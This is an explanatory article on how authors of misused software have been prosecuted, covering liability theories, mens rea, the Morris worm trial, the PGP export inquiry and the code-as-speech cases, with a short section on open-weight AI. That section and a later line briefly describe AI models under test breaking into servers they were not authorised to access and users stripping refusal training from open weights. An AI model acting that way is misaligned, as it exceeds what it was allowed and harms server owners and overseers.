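# Criminal and Security-State Treatment of Researchers Whose Tools Are Misused: Cases from the Morris Worm to Open-Weight AI

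## How writing a tool can become a crime

Governments have investigated, arrested and prosecuted people for writing software that others then used to commit crimes. They have also treated some research as a threat to national security and pursued the researchers. Such cases go back at least to 1988, the year of the Morris worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. Since then, authorities in several countries have pursued developers of encryption software, file-sharing programs and cryptocurrency tools. By 2026, people who published or tested AI models had reason to study these cases.

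When one person writes software and another does harm with it, prosecutors have four ways to charge the author. These differ a good deal in what prosecutors must prove about the author's actions and state of mind.

### Four routes to a charge

Direct liability is guilt for what the accused did. Suppose a security researcher writes a program that tries common passwords and uses it to break into a hospital's patient database without permission. Writing the program was legal, but using it to break in was a crime, which in the United States would be charged under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against computer intrusion.

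Complicity is guilt for helping, encouraging or agreeing to another person's crime. For example, a programmer might sell a mass-mailing script to a man who has told her he will use it to trick pensioners out of their savings, then rewrite it to get past the banks' filters when they start to catch his messages. Even if she never sends a message herself, she can be punished under the federal aiding-and-abetting statute as though she had. If the two of them agreed on the plan, prosecutors can add a conspiracy charge, which they can prove even if the fraud never happens.

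A tool offence is a crime of making, supplying or possessing a certain kind of tool, whether or not anyone uses it. For example, a student in Britain who offers a password-stealing program on a forum, believing that people will probably use it on others' accounts, commits an offence even if nobody downloads it.

A licensing offence is doing something without a required permit or registration. For example, an engineer who emails export-controlled source code to a collaborator abroad without applying for a licence may have committed a crime even if the collaborator uses the code for an honest project, because the offence is the unlicensed transfer. American rules also treat giving controlled source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export.

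One act can support several of these charges. A prosecutor who doubts she can prove complicity may well prefer a tool or licensing charge, since neither requires her to prove anything about the person who misused the software.

### The mental element

Most of these cases depend on what the programmer intended. Intent is harder to establish than what a program does, which anyone can usually check in the code. Lawyers call the state of mind that a crime requires its mental element, or *mens rea*.

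American federal law has no standard set of mental elements. Courts often borrow from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that legal scholars drew up in 1962. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the code's four levels with a patron holding a drinking glass on a crowded rooftop. A patron who throws the glass at a fan of the other team, hoping to hit him, acts purposefully (older statutes say "intentionally"). One who drops it over a crowd, practically certain that it will hit somebody but not wishing to hit anyone, acts knowingly. One who stands it on the ledge, aware of a substantial risk that it will fall on someone, acts recklessly. One who stands it there without thinking of the danger, when a reasonable person would have seen it, acts negligently. A programmer whose software is used by thieves could have written the same program with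 any of these four mental states.

Foster (2021) notes in *Mens Rea* that negligence is seldom enough for a federal crime. When a statute does not mention a mental state, courts ordinarily assume Congress meant to require at least knowledge. The exceptions are "strict liability" offences, mostly involving dangerous things such as explosives and toxic substances, where the accused's state of mind does not matter.

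Wilfulness is the hardest of the terms to define. To act knowingly, a person usually has to know only the facts. To act wilfully, in the common reading, she also has to know that her conduct is unlawful, at least in a general way, though she need not know which law she is breaking. This matters a great deal for licensing offences. An engineer who has never heard of export control knows that she is emailing source code abroad, but she is not acting wilfully. An old message in which she wrote "we probably need a licence for this, let's not ask" would be evidence of wilfulness.

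Not asking is also risky where a crime requires only knowledge. Every federal appeals court accepts that "wilful blindness" can substitute for knowledge. According to Foster, the courts broadly agree that the defendant must have believed it highly probable that a fact was true and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A developer would meet both conditions if he strongly suspected that a customer ran a ransomware gang and told his support staff never to pass on what customers said about their work.

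Motive is separate from intent. The researcher who broke into the hospital database may have wanted only to show that it was insecure, but she intended the break-in, and a defendant with good motives can still be guilty. Good motives help mainly when a prosecutor decides whether to bring the case and when a judge passes sentence. The statute's wording can also help a defendant. Until 1986 the CFAA covered people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorisation. Congress changed that to "intentionally", and the Senate report explained that the forbidden access must have been the person's conscious objective.

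### When helping counts as a crime

The leading American authority on complicity is the Supreme Court's *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), which arose from a marijuana sale at which somebody fired a gun. A person aids and abets a crime if he takes an affirmative act to further it, intending to facilitate it. His intent must cover the whole crime charged. Someone who actively takes part in a scheme has that intent if he learned what the scheme involved while he could still walk away.

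The first half of the test is easy to meet. Any amount of help with any part of the crime is enough, so supplying a program could well qualify. Liability then depends almost entirely on intent, and the Supreme Court left that question open for people in the position of most tool authors. In a footnote, it set aside the case of a gun-shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used", and expressed no view on what would make such a seller an accomplice. Someone who posts a program on a public website and later hears that criminals use it is much more like the gun seller than like a man who goes along to a drug deal. Justice Alito, dissenting in part, pointed to a tension in the Court's earlier decisions, some of which seem to require purpose while others seem to accept knowledge. An author who keeps distributing a program after reading about its misuse is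 in far more danger if knowledge is enough. Even then, it is arguable whether she must know of a particular crime or only that misuse goes on.

An author cannot take back copies of her software that strangers have already downloaded. If she learns of a crime only after posting the code, then under the reasoning in *Rosemond*, which requires advance knowledge, the posting should not make her an accomplice to it. An update she releases after learning of the crime could be treated differently.

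In Britain, section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to make or supply a program intending it to be used in a computer crime. It is also a crime to supply one "believing that it is likely" to be used that way, even without wanting that. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The second offence covers supplying and offering to supply but not making, so a person could lawfully write such a program and then commit the offence by putting it online.

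Parliament has since gone further for one kind of AI tool. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply a thing "made or adapted for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A person accused of possessing or supplying such a tool has to prove that they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. As of August 2026, ministers had not yet brought the section into force. The Home Office says in its factsheet on the Act that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at people who optimise models for abuse. That is some reassurance, but a court will apply the wording of the Act rather than the factsheet.

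### From investigation to verdict

A federal case in the United States begins with an investigation, and the person under investigation often learns of it only when agents carry out a search. A judge approves the warrant based on the agents' sworn statement, without hearing from the owner, and the agents take laptops, phones and drives. A programmer can lose unpublished work and the equipment they need to earn a living, and getting the equipment back can take months or longer.

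The prosecutor next presents evidence in private to a grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether it is strong enough to require a trial. If it is, the grand jury issues a formal charge called an indictment. A federal felony case needs an indictment unless the defendant waives it, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Steps in the Federal Criminal Process* explains. The defendant then appears before a judge, who decides between jail and release until trial. Release can come with electronic monitoring, drug tests and regular reports to an officer, according to the U.S. Courts' *Criminal Cases*. The defendant pleads guilty or goes to trial, where the government must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. A defendant convicted at trial can appeal, but the government cannot appeal an acquittal.

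At any point before charging, the prosecutor can also decide not to bring the case, which lawyers call a declination. Motivans (2025) found in *Federal Justice Statistics, 2023* that federal prosecutors declined to pursue 26 percent of the suspects whose matters they closed that year, after a median of 643 days. They declined 41 percent, after a median of 670 days, in the category that includes conspiracy and aiding and abetting, which also covers tax fraud, bribery and many other offenses. Prosecutors usually have no duty to tell a suspect that they have declined the case.

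Few federal defendants go to trial. Of those whose cases ended in fiscal 2023, 89 percent pleaded guilty, and judges or prosecutors dropped the charges against another 8.5 percent. Juries or judges convicted 2.2 percent at trial and acquitted 0.4 percent, so roughly 15 percent of those who went to trial won. The median time from the filing of the case was 475 days to an acquittal and 797 days to sentencing after a conviction at trial. Most of these cases involved immigration, drugs or guns, so the figures are a rough guide at best for software authors. Cases from the FBI, which handles much of the country's computer crime, may be a closer guide. TRAC's *March 2025 Prosecution and Conviction Trends* (2025) gives an average of 810 days between an FBI referral and a sentence or not-guilty verdict.

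Much of the harm from a criminal case comes before any verdict, and some of it falls on people who are never charged. Courts appoint lawyers for defendants who cannot afford one, and about eight in ten federal defendants have such a lawyer. A researcher on a decent salary may not qualify, and a person who is only under investigation generally has no right to an appointed lawyer. A lawyer will probably advise the researcher to say nothing in public, and the researcher's employer or university may not want to wait two years for the outcome.

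### What a state can do without a conviction

Security agencies and other parts of government can also take measures that need no jury and no proof beyond reasonable doubt. The person affected often cannot see the evidence.

- Some governments, China's among them, stop people from leaving the country, sometimes without any charge.
- A consular officer can refuse a US visa on a reasonable suspicion that the applicant is coming to evade export controls on technology. Courts very rarely review such refusals.
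- An agency can suspend a research grant while it looks into the person who holds it.
- An official can withdraw a security clearance, and with it any job that depends on one. Since 1988 the US Supreme Court has left the merits of those decisions largely to the executive branch.
- The Treasury can put a person on a sanctions list, which freezes his property in the United States and bars Americans from dealing with him.
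- A special court that sits in secret can authorise surveillance of someone whom the government believes to be an agent of a foreign power. The target normally finds out only if prosecutors want to use the results in a case.
- The FBI can demand customer records from a phone or internet company by letter, without a judge, and can forbid the company to mention it. Inventors can get a secret order of their own: the US patent office can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention, and disobeying is a crime.

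### Open-weight models and AI safety research

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves, can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them, and users can remove the training and filters meant to make the model refuse harmful requests. AI safety research is the study of how AI systems go wrong and how to prevent it. Much of it involves producing bad behaviour on purpose, for instance by red teaming, which means trying to make a system fail or do harm in order to find its weaknesses.

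Both kinds of work could lead to any of the four charges. A researcher might run a model on a hacking exercise and have it break into a stranger's server, and she could be directly liable if she intended this or knew it would happen. A developer might keep tuning a model for a customer he knows is running scams. Once the British offence is in force, a tester who keeps a copy of an abuse-image generator to study it would need official permission or would have to prove that she was preventing or investigating crime. Someone might share weights or training code with a foreign colleague without the licence that export rules require. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, rates the current risk of direct liability for developers of generative AI as low.

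## The Morris worm prosecution, 1988 to 1991

Robert Tappan Morris wrote the Morris worm, ran it himself on other people's computers and crashed many of them by mistake. The courts had to decide whether a person who intends to break into computers, but not to do harm, is also guilty of the harm. The case concerned direct liability because nobody else misused his program, so the courts did not have to consider when an author is liable for someone else's crime.

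### The worm

In the autumn of 1988 Morris was a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell University. His father was chief scientist of the government's National Computer Security Center. Morris had talked with fellow students about the security of computer networks and his ability to get past it, and in October he began writing a program to show how weak that security was. The worm got into computers through bugs in two common network programs, through a feature that let some users of one machine use another without a password, and by guessing passwords. *United States v. Morris* (1991), the opinion of the federal appeals court covering New York, is the main source for the facts of the case.

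Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without anyone noticing. He designed it to use little computing time and made it hard to read, so that other programmers could not easily kill it. He also knew that several copies on one machine would slow it down and eventually crash it, so he had the worm check whether each computer already had a copy. Programmers could protect a computer by making it falsely answer "yes", so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer.

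The one-in-seven ratio was far too high. Morris had expected few repeat visits, and he had counted on people shutting their computers down every week or two, which would kill any copies that had built up. Eugene Spafford, a Purdue University computer scientist who studied the worm at the time, records in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that one machine in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts in seven and a half hours, all from Cornell. If each attempt had reached the worm's check for an existing copy, the ratio would have left about thirty extra copies on that machine.

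Morris released the worm on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to hide that it came from Cornell. It hit an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet within 24 hours, according to the FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018). When Morris saw how fast it was spreading, he called a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping it. The worm had clogged the network so badly that the message took more than a day to get through.

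Universities, military sites and medical research centres had to clean up after the worm, at an estimated cost of $200 to more than $53,000 per site. The worm did not delete anything, and Spafford found no code in it meant to cause damage. He also found nothing that would have stopped it spreading, and he thought it unlikely that Morris had released it by accident or meant it to stay small.

Morris's motive is less certain than the court's account suggests, because he has never explained himself in public. He also refused to speak to a commission that Cornell set up, so it could only guess at his reasons. The commission concluded that the worm was neither the creation of a genius nor the act of a criminal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*.

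### The charge and the trial

Prosecutors took more than eight months to charge Morris. In July 1989 a grand jury in Syracuse, New York, indicted him on one felony count under the CFAA, which carried a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The Justice Department attributed the delay to the time needed to gather evidence. *Grand Jury Indicts Student For Crippling Nationwide Computer Network* (Markoff, 1989) cites legal experts who gave a different reason, that officials doubted they could prove Morris had intended to cripple the network. The local US attorney had considered letting Morris plead guilty to a misdemeanour, but his superiors in Washington apparently resisted because they wanted to show that they took computer crime seriously.

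At trial Morris did not deny writing or releasing the worm. He testified that it was an experiment that got out of control because he made a programming error. His lawyers argued that he had not intended damage and that the losses were too small for the felony. But the trial judge, Howard Munson, held that the government had to prove intent only for the break-in, so an honest mistake about the damage was no defence. The jury convicted Morris on 22 January 1990.

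### Intent to enter or intent to harm

The offence then covered anyone who "intentionally accesses a Federal interest computer without authorization" and thereby damages information or "prevents authorized use" of the computer, causing losses of at least $1,000 within a year. "Federal interest" computers were mainly those of the government and banks, but they also included computers used in an offence that crossed state lines. The main question on appeal was whether "intentionally" applied only to the access or also to the damage.

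The government first argued that the comma after "authorization" separated the adverb "intentionally" from everything that followed. The appeal judges did not think a comma could settle the matter, because courts have often applied such adverbs to later phrases whatever the punctuation. They turned to the statute's legislative history.

Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in 1986 to protect people who stumbled into someone else's files, a concern unrelated to damage. The judges then compared the offence with the 1984 version it replaced, which used "knowingly" twice, once for the access and again for using, changing or destroying information. The new version put "intentionally" before the access but no such word before the damage.

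Morris replied that some other offences in the same section stated a mental element twice because they required two different ones. For example, the offence about national defence secrets combined knowing access with an intent, or reason to believe, that the information would harm the United States. Where one standard applied throughout, he argued, Congress needed to state it only once. The judges found this plausible for those offences, but it did not explain why Congress had repeated the same word in the 1984 text.

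Morris also had support from congressional reports. The Senate committee had written that the new offence would punish "those who intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and the House committee had called it a "malicious damage" felony. The Second Circuit dismissed these passages as isolated language. This is the weakest part of the opinion, since malicious damage implies intent. The Justice Department's hesitation before the indictment also suggests that the government's reading was not obvious. The court's best evidence was that Congress had dropped the second adverb, and judges usually give more weight to a change in a statute's wording than to a committee's description of it.

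The court upheld the conviction on 7 March 1991, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Under the ruling, anyone who intentionally broke into a computer was guilty of a felony if the break-in caused $1,000 in losses, even if they had tried to prevent them.

### What counted as unauthorised access

Morris also argued that he had only exceeded his authorised access, which the offence did not cover. He had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, all of which were on the network, so he was also allowed to send mail to other machines and look up information about their users. The worm exploited flaws in the two programs that performed these tasks.

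The judges replied that Morris had not used either program "in any way related to their intended function". He had found holes that gave him a special way into other people's computers, rather than sending mail or looking anyone up. The judges accepted that some uses of such programs might fall into a "nebulous area", but did not think his came close to it.

The court's reasoning about intended use could reach a lot of security research, because finding a flaw often means using a program in a way its designers never intended. But the court did not rely on that reasoning entirely. The worm also guessed passwords on computers where Morris had no account, which supported the verdict regardless of how the programs were meant to be used. A researcher who sends odd input to a public server but never gets past a password could therefore argue that her case is different. Since 2022, Justice Department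 policy has been not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, but the statute contains no such exception.

Morris also pointed out that the Senate report described the offence as "aimed at 'outsiders'", people with no right to use any federal interest computer. The judges answered with an example from the same report, in which a Labor Department employee uses the department's computers to break into the FBI's, to show that permission to use one computer did not protect a person who broke into another.

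### The sentence

Morris came up for sentencing on 4 May 1990. At the time, federal judges used sentencing guidelines, which had a points system for turning the offence and the defendant's record into a range of months in prison. A judge could depart from the range but had to explain why.

Lawrence Kestenbaum, a Cornell graduate student and lawyer, attended the hearing and described it in Computer Underground Digest's *Observation of Robert Morris Sentencing* (1990). The report prepared for the judge had treated the crime as fraud, added points for Morris's special skills and arrived at a sentence of just under two years, which Kestenbaum thought was 21 months. The defence replied that there had been no fraud or greed, and that the closest match was destruction of property, which carried less time. The Roanoke Times (1990) reported that prosecutors had asked for the maximum of five years,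 but Kestenbaum heard the prosecutor ask in court only for some jail time.

Munson announced that none of the sentencing guidelines applied to the case or was even analogous to it, so he was free to choose the sentence. He gave Morris three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, and made him pay the costs of his supervision. Kestenbaum thought outsiders underestimated how good Morris looked beside the typical defendant, who might have a criminal record or a history of violence.

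Other engineers also helped Morris. In *Happy birthday, Morris Worm!*, Chiappa (2017) recalled organising a court filing about the sentence on behalf of the group that steers the internet's technical standards. He thought years in prison would be wrong for someone whose program had not deleted or stolen any data. He did not know how much the filing influenced the judge.

The case had lasted 28 months by the time of the appeal ruling. Cornell suspended Morris and rejected him when he applied to return several years later. He worked as a programmer, helped found an internet commerce company and completed a doctorate at Harvard in 1999. By 2003 he was an associate professor at MIT, where he worked on networks rather than security. He was not sentenced to prison, but he had come close to losing both his freedom and his career.

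### The damage offences since Morris

When the grand jury indicted Morris, Congress was already considering bills to make such prosecutions easier. Congress replaced the damage offence in 1994 and again in 1996, when it created the three tiers that still exist. The tiers differ mainly in the accused's state of mind about the damage. The table gives their present form, from the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

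| Offence | What the accused did | State of mind about the damage | Maximum prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly caused "the transmission of a program, information, code, or command" | Intentional: "intentionally causes damage without authorization" | 10 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year |
| 1030(a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation | Reckless: "recklessly causes damage" | 5 years with a listed harm, otherwise 1 year |
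| 1030(a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation | Strict: "causes damage and loss", with no mental element for either | 1 year |

The listed harms are:

- losses of at least $5,000 in a year
- interference with medical care
- physical injury
- a threat to public health or safety
- damage to a government computer used for justice, defence or national security
- damage to ten or more protected computers in a year

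Intentional damage can bring up to 20 years in prison if the offender knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury, and up to life if he knowingly or recklessly causes death. A repeat offender faces up to 20 years for intentional or reckless damage and up to 10 years for the strict offence.

The definitions are broad. A "protected computer" includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication, which covers nearly every machine on the internet. "Damage" is "any impairment to the integrity or availability" of data or a system. "Loss" includes the cost of responding to the incident and restoring the system, so most of the cost of cleaning up after the Morris worm would count.

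Congress's 1996 rewrite of the law partly adopted the distinction Morris had argued for unsuccessfully. Accidental damage after an intentional break-in is still a crime, as the court had held, but a first offence is now a misdemeanour. To convict Morris of a felony today, prosecutors would have to prove at least recklessness. They would have good evidence, because he knew that multiple copies crash computers and still chose to override his own check against them one time in seven. He could answer that he honestly thought this rate was low enough to be safe, which would make him careless rather than reckless. Prosecutors might also charge him with intentional damage, arguing that planting a hidden program on a stranger's machine itself damages the machine's integrity. That charge would expose him to ten years in prison, twice the maximum he faced in 1989.

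The intentional tier does not require unauthorised access, so it can cover an employee who releases destructive code from a valid account. The other two tiers require the accused to have intended the unauthorised access, so they fit poorly when a researcher did not expect a program to break in, as may be true of some of the 2026 breaches by AI models under test.

Two later changes matter more for people who only write software. In 2001 Congress barred civil lawsuits under the CFAA over the negligent design of software, which protects an author whose code is merely faulty. In 2008 it made conspiracy to commit any CFAA offence punishable under the CFAA itself, so an author who agrees to help with someone else's attack can face the same penalties.

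## The PGP export investigation, 1991 to 1996

Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Boulder, Colorado, wrote an encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) and gave it away in June 1991. Copies soon spread abroad, and from 1993 to 1996 federal prosecutors considered charging him with exporting munitions without a licence. Unlike Morris, Zimmermann had not broken into anyone's computer. Prosecutors would have had to show only that PGP had left the country without a licence and that he was wilfully responsible. The case did not depend on how people used the program, although some criminals used it to hide records of drug deals and human rights groups used it to protect witnesses.

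### Why encryption counted as a munition

The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 allows the President to designate items as "defense articles" and makes it a crime to export them without a licence. In the early 1990s the State Department ran the licensing system under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which contained the United States Munitions List. The list covered tanks, body armour, radar and cryptographic software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality of information" (Stay 1997, *Cryptic Controversy*). There were exemptions for bank machines, weak encryption and some mass-market software, but the State Department ruled that PGP was not exportable.

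The export controls dated from a time when governments were almost the only users of strong encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, wanted to keep reading them. A State Department official argued in a later lawsuit that the spread of encryption products would help foreign intelligence targets, terrorists and drug smugglers hide their messages.

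PGP came with its source code, the human-readable text of the program. In 2004, Robert Morris senior, the father of the worm's author, who had by then retired from the NSA, told Zimmermann that this had particularly concerned the agency because it feared the code would teach a lot of people to write strong encryption software. Zimmermann (2021) recounts the conversation in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*.

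ITAR defined an export as sending or taking a defence article out of the United States "in any manner". The definition also covered disclosing technical data to a foreign person inside the United States. It did not mention computer networks, and no court had decided whether a person exported a program by putting it on an American computer from which foreigners could copy it.

The export rules made an exception for information in the public domain, such as books on sale in shops or papers given at open conferences. Many software developers thought it covered programs that anyone could get for free. The government held that the exception applied only to technical data and that encryption software was a separately listed item.

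Anyone who wilfully broke these rules faced up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Zimmermann would have faced 51 months if convicted, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted*, and Arthur (1996), in *US spares Internet code-master*, called 51 months the maximum. That figure almost certainly came from the federal sentencing guidelines, where 51 months was the top of the range for a first offender at offence level 22, so it was an estimate of the longest sentence he was likely to get rather than the legal maximum. The guideline has since become harsher, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2005 Federal Sentencing Guidelines* start at level 26 for most unlicensed arms exports, which means 63 to 78 months for a first offender.

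### How PGP reached Usenet

In 1991 a US Senate bill contained a non-binding resolution that makers of secure communications equipment should build in "trap doors" through which the government could read anyone's messages. Zimmermann hurried to finish PGP, missing five mortgage payments while he wrote it. He told a court in *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann* that he wanted Americans to have strong encryption before it became illegal.

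PGP lets people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a password. Each user has a public key, which anyone can use to scramble a message to that user, and a private key, which is needed to unscramble it. The method was more than ten years old by 1991, but PGP made it easy to use on a home computer.

On 5 June 1991 Zimmermann sent PGP to two friends, Allan Hoeltje and Kelly Goen. Hoeltje posted it on Peacenet, an internet service for political activists. Goen posted it on Usenet, a worldwide system of discussion groups in which each computer passed messages on to the next. He also put it on bulletin boards, computers that people dialled into to swap files. At Zimmermann's request, Goen marked the Usenet posting "US only".

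Zimmermann recalls in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001) that he barely knew what a newsgroup was and thought the label controlled where the posting went. The label was only advisory, and the program soon spread abroad. Volunteers around the world helped him write a much-improved second version, which they released in September 1992 in about ten languages.

### Three years as a target

Customs agents first visited Zimmermann in February 1993 to ask about the "export" of PGP, according to Reason's *Code Blues*. By September a federal grand jury in San Jose, California, was investigating, with assistant US attorney William Keane in charge. Zimmermann wrote in *PGP Customs investigation subpoena* (1993) that he was the principal target. Customs had told him that the State Department's ruling on PGP had prompted the move to a grand jury.

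The grand jury's first subpoenas went to two software companies. ViaCrypt, of Phoenix, Arizona, was about to sell a licensed version of PGP. It had to produce all records since June 1991 that involved international distribution and related to PGP, Zimmermann or anyone acting for him. Austin Code Works, in Texas, sold Moby Crypto, a nine-megabyte collection of encryption source code that included PGP.

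In *Subpoena served on Crypto*, the collection's editor, Ward (1993), reported that an NSA employee had phoned the company with concerns about exports. Ward faxed her a letter arguing that the same code appeared in books and journals that Americans were free to export. Two days later, at 10:30 p.m., a customs agent served the subpoena. According to *Federal Inquiry on Software Examines Privacy Programs* (Markoff, 1993), both companies said they had no plans to sell abroad.

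On 9 November 1994, customs agents stopped Zimmermann at Dulles airport, near Washington, on his way home from a speaking tour in Europe. They searched his luggage and questioned him about the case. He asked repeatedly for a lawyer, and the agents refused, although they knew he had one. They also told him to expect the same treatment every time he returned to the country.

Garfinkel, a journalist who wrote a book about PGP, reported in *Wired* that Zimmermann had gone to Europe to tell the world how to use the program. Zimmermann's lead lawyer, Philip Dubois, wrote to correct him, saying that Zimmermann had talked only about public policy and had deliberately avoided technical matters. Other American cryptographers discussed technical matters at foreign conferences all the time, but they were not under investigation.

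The defence could have ruined Zimmermann financially. Miller's *Phil Zimmermann Legal Defense Fund Appeal* cites Dubois's estimate that a prosecution would cost $100,000 to $150,000 before lawyers' fees, and perhaps $300,000 with them. Six lawyers worked on the case, mostly for free, and supporters around the world donated money for the other costs. Few suspects attract so much help. A second person, whom the defence team never named, was also under investigation and had a separate unpaid lawyer.

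Zimmermann's career survived. The inquiry made PGP better known, and later in 1996 he was chairman of a new company that sold encryption products.

### The decision not to prosecute

On 11 January 1996 Keane sent Dubois a two-sentence letter saying that Zimmermann "will not be prosecuted in connection with the posting to USENET" and that the investigation was closed. Dubois (1996) published the text in *News Release* and thanked Keane for telling him at all. The US attorney, Michael Yamaguchi, announced that his office would not prosecute anyone else over the posting, and gave no reasons. Keane told reporters that the law had not changed. *Zimmermann case dropped*, in The Irish Times, quoted him as saying that anyone planning to put encryption on the internet had "better check with the State Department first".

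Lawyers and journalists suggested several reasons for the decision not to prosecute, including the difficulty of proof. Prosecutors would have had to persuade a court, for the first time, that posting a program on the internet was an export. Because Goen had posted the program on Usenet, they would also have had to charge Zimmermann with complicity and prove that he meant it to go abroad.

The "US only" label would have helped both sides. It suggests that Zimmermann knew the law restricted exports, which is part of what wilfulness requires, but also that he tried to obey it. Prosecutors could have pointed out that the other friend had posted PGP on Peacenet, which activists all over the world could use. It would also have helped them to know that Zimmermann had wanted PGP to spread worldwide, as he admitted 25 years after the case closed. He had kept quiet about this during the investigation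 because it would have helped to prove intent.

Zimmermann probably could not have argued that PGP did not belong on the Munitions List, because the Act bars courts from reviewing such designations. Under a similar law for civilian goods, the federal appeals court that covers California had already refused to let an exporter of laser mirrors dispute whether his mirrors were on the control list. Zimmermann's defence would therefore have depended heavily on the meaning of "export", intent and the Constitution.

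The statute of limitations explains at most the timing of the decision not to prosecute. Federal prosecutors generally have five years from an offence to bring charges, and Dubois had said that the grand jury had until June 1996. The office could still have indicted when it dropped the case, five months before that deadline.

Prosecutors also risked having a court strike down the export rules as a violation of the First Amendment. Stay describes a 1983 letter in which the Justice Department told a congressman that applying ITAR to technical data from people with no part in potentially dangerous foreign conduct raised "serious constitutional problems". By 1996 a mathematician, Daniel Bernstein, was already challenging the rules in the same federal district where the grand jury sat. Losing Zimmermann's case on First Amendment grounds could have endangered the licensing of all encryption software.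 Dubois listed this risk among his possible explanations, along with the simpler one that his client had not broken the law.

Garfinkel told Weise (1996), in *U.S. Attorney Won't Prosecute Author of Computer Encryption Program*, that prosecutors dropped the case to avoid the "public relations nightmare" of a trial but still wanted everyone to be scared. He had no inside evidence, but a trial would certainly have been awkward. By 1995 the publishing arm of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was selling PGP's complete source code as a $55 book. It had asked the State Department whether export controls applied to the book, and the department never replied. According to IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996), Keane consulted the Justice Department and other administration officials before he closed the case, so policy may well have influenced his decision along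 with the evidence.

The problem of proof and the constitutional risk are the best supported of these reasons, and either could have been enough on its own.

### Code as speech

Three people who wanted to publish encryption code asked a court to rule on the export controls, which Zimmermann never had the chance to do.

In February 1994 Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier with source code printed in the back. The department said it did not control the book's export. Karn then asked about a diskette holding the same code, and the department classified the diskette as a defence article. He appealed twice within the department, lost both times and sued in September 1995.

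Richey (1996), in *Karn v. US Dept. of State*, ruled for the government. He read the Act as barring courts from reviewing the decision that the diskette was a munition. He also rejected the claim that the rule violated free speech. He assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but held that the government was regulating what the diskette could do, regardless of the ideas it expressed. Such a rule had to pass only the fairly lenient test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about draft-card burning. Under that test, a rule must serve an important government interest unrelated to suppressing expression and restrict speech no more than that interest requires. In 1997, after the government had changed its regulations, the appeals court sent the case back to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia.

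As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and wanted to publish it as an academic paper, as source code and as a set of instructions in English. The State Department told him that he needed a licence for each of them. According to *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice*, an account by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, he would have had to register as an arms dealer before he could get one. The department conceded that he could publish the paper without a licence, but only after he sued.

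In April 1996 Marilyn Hall Patel, the trial judge in *Bernstein v. United States Department of State*, held that source code was speech. That December she held that the licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint (Patel, 1996). A prior restraint is a rule that blocks publication in advance, for example by requiring official permission, and American courts rarely accept one.

A panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. By then the Commerce Department had taken over encryption licensing. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Fletcher (1999) first considered the licensing officials' power to refuse any export that was not "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", and thought this standard was hardly a limit. If officials referred an application to the President, he had no deadline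 for deciding it, and the applicant could not challenge the final decision in court. Fletcher thought that power this broad would lead authors to censor themselves even if the officials were honest.

Judge Fletcher then had to decide whether the rules were closely enough connected to expression, since a permit system for a purely physical product would not raise the same problem. She concluded that they were, because people write source code for other people to read, and a computer cannot use it until another program has translated it into machine instructions. Cryptographers use source code "in much the same way that mathematicians use equations", she wrote in a passage quoted in *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. But she did not hold that all software is speech. Judge Nelson dissented, arguing that encryption source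 code mainly served to control a computer, so exporting it was mostly conduct.

The ruling lasted less than five months. On 30 September 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (Hug, 1999), the court ordered a rehearing before a larger group of its judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so the opinion binds no court. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing took place, and the larger group never ruled.

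Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, Ohio, taught a course on computers and the law. He had told Bernstein's court that he censored his own work for fear of breaking the export rules. He wanted to put encryption programs on his website. The Commerce Department told him that he needed a licence for most of them but could freely export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained code. In 1998 a federal judge in Ohio ruled against him because source code is mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering Ohio, reversed the ruling in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Because code is also functional, the court said that judges should apply the lenient *O'Brien* test to rules about its function. It sent the case back for the trial judge to consider the new regulations.

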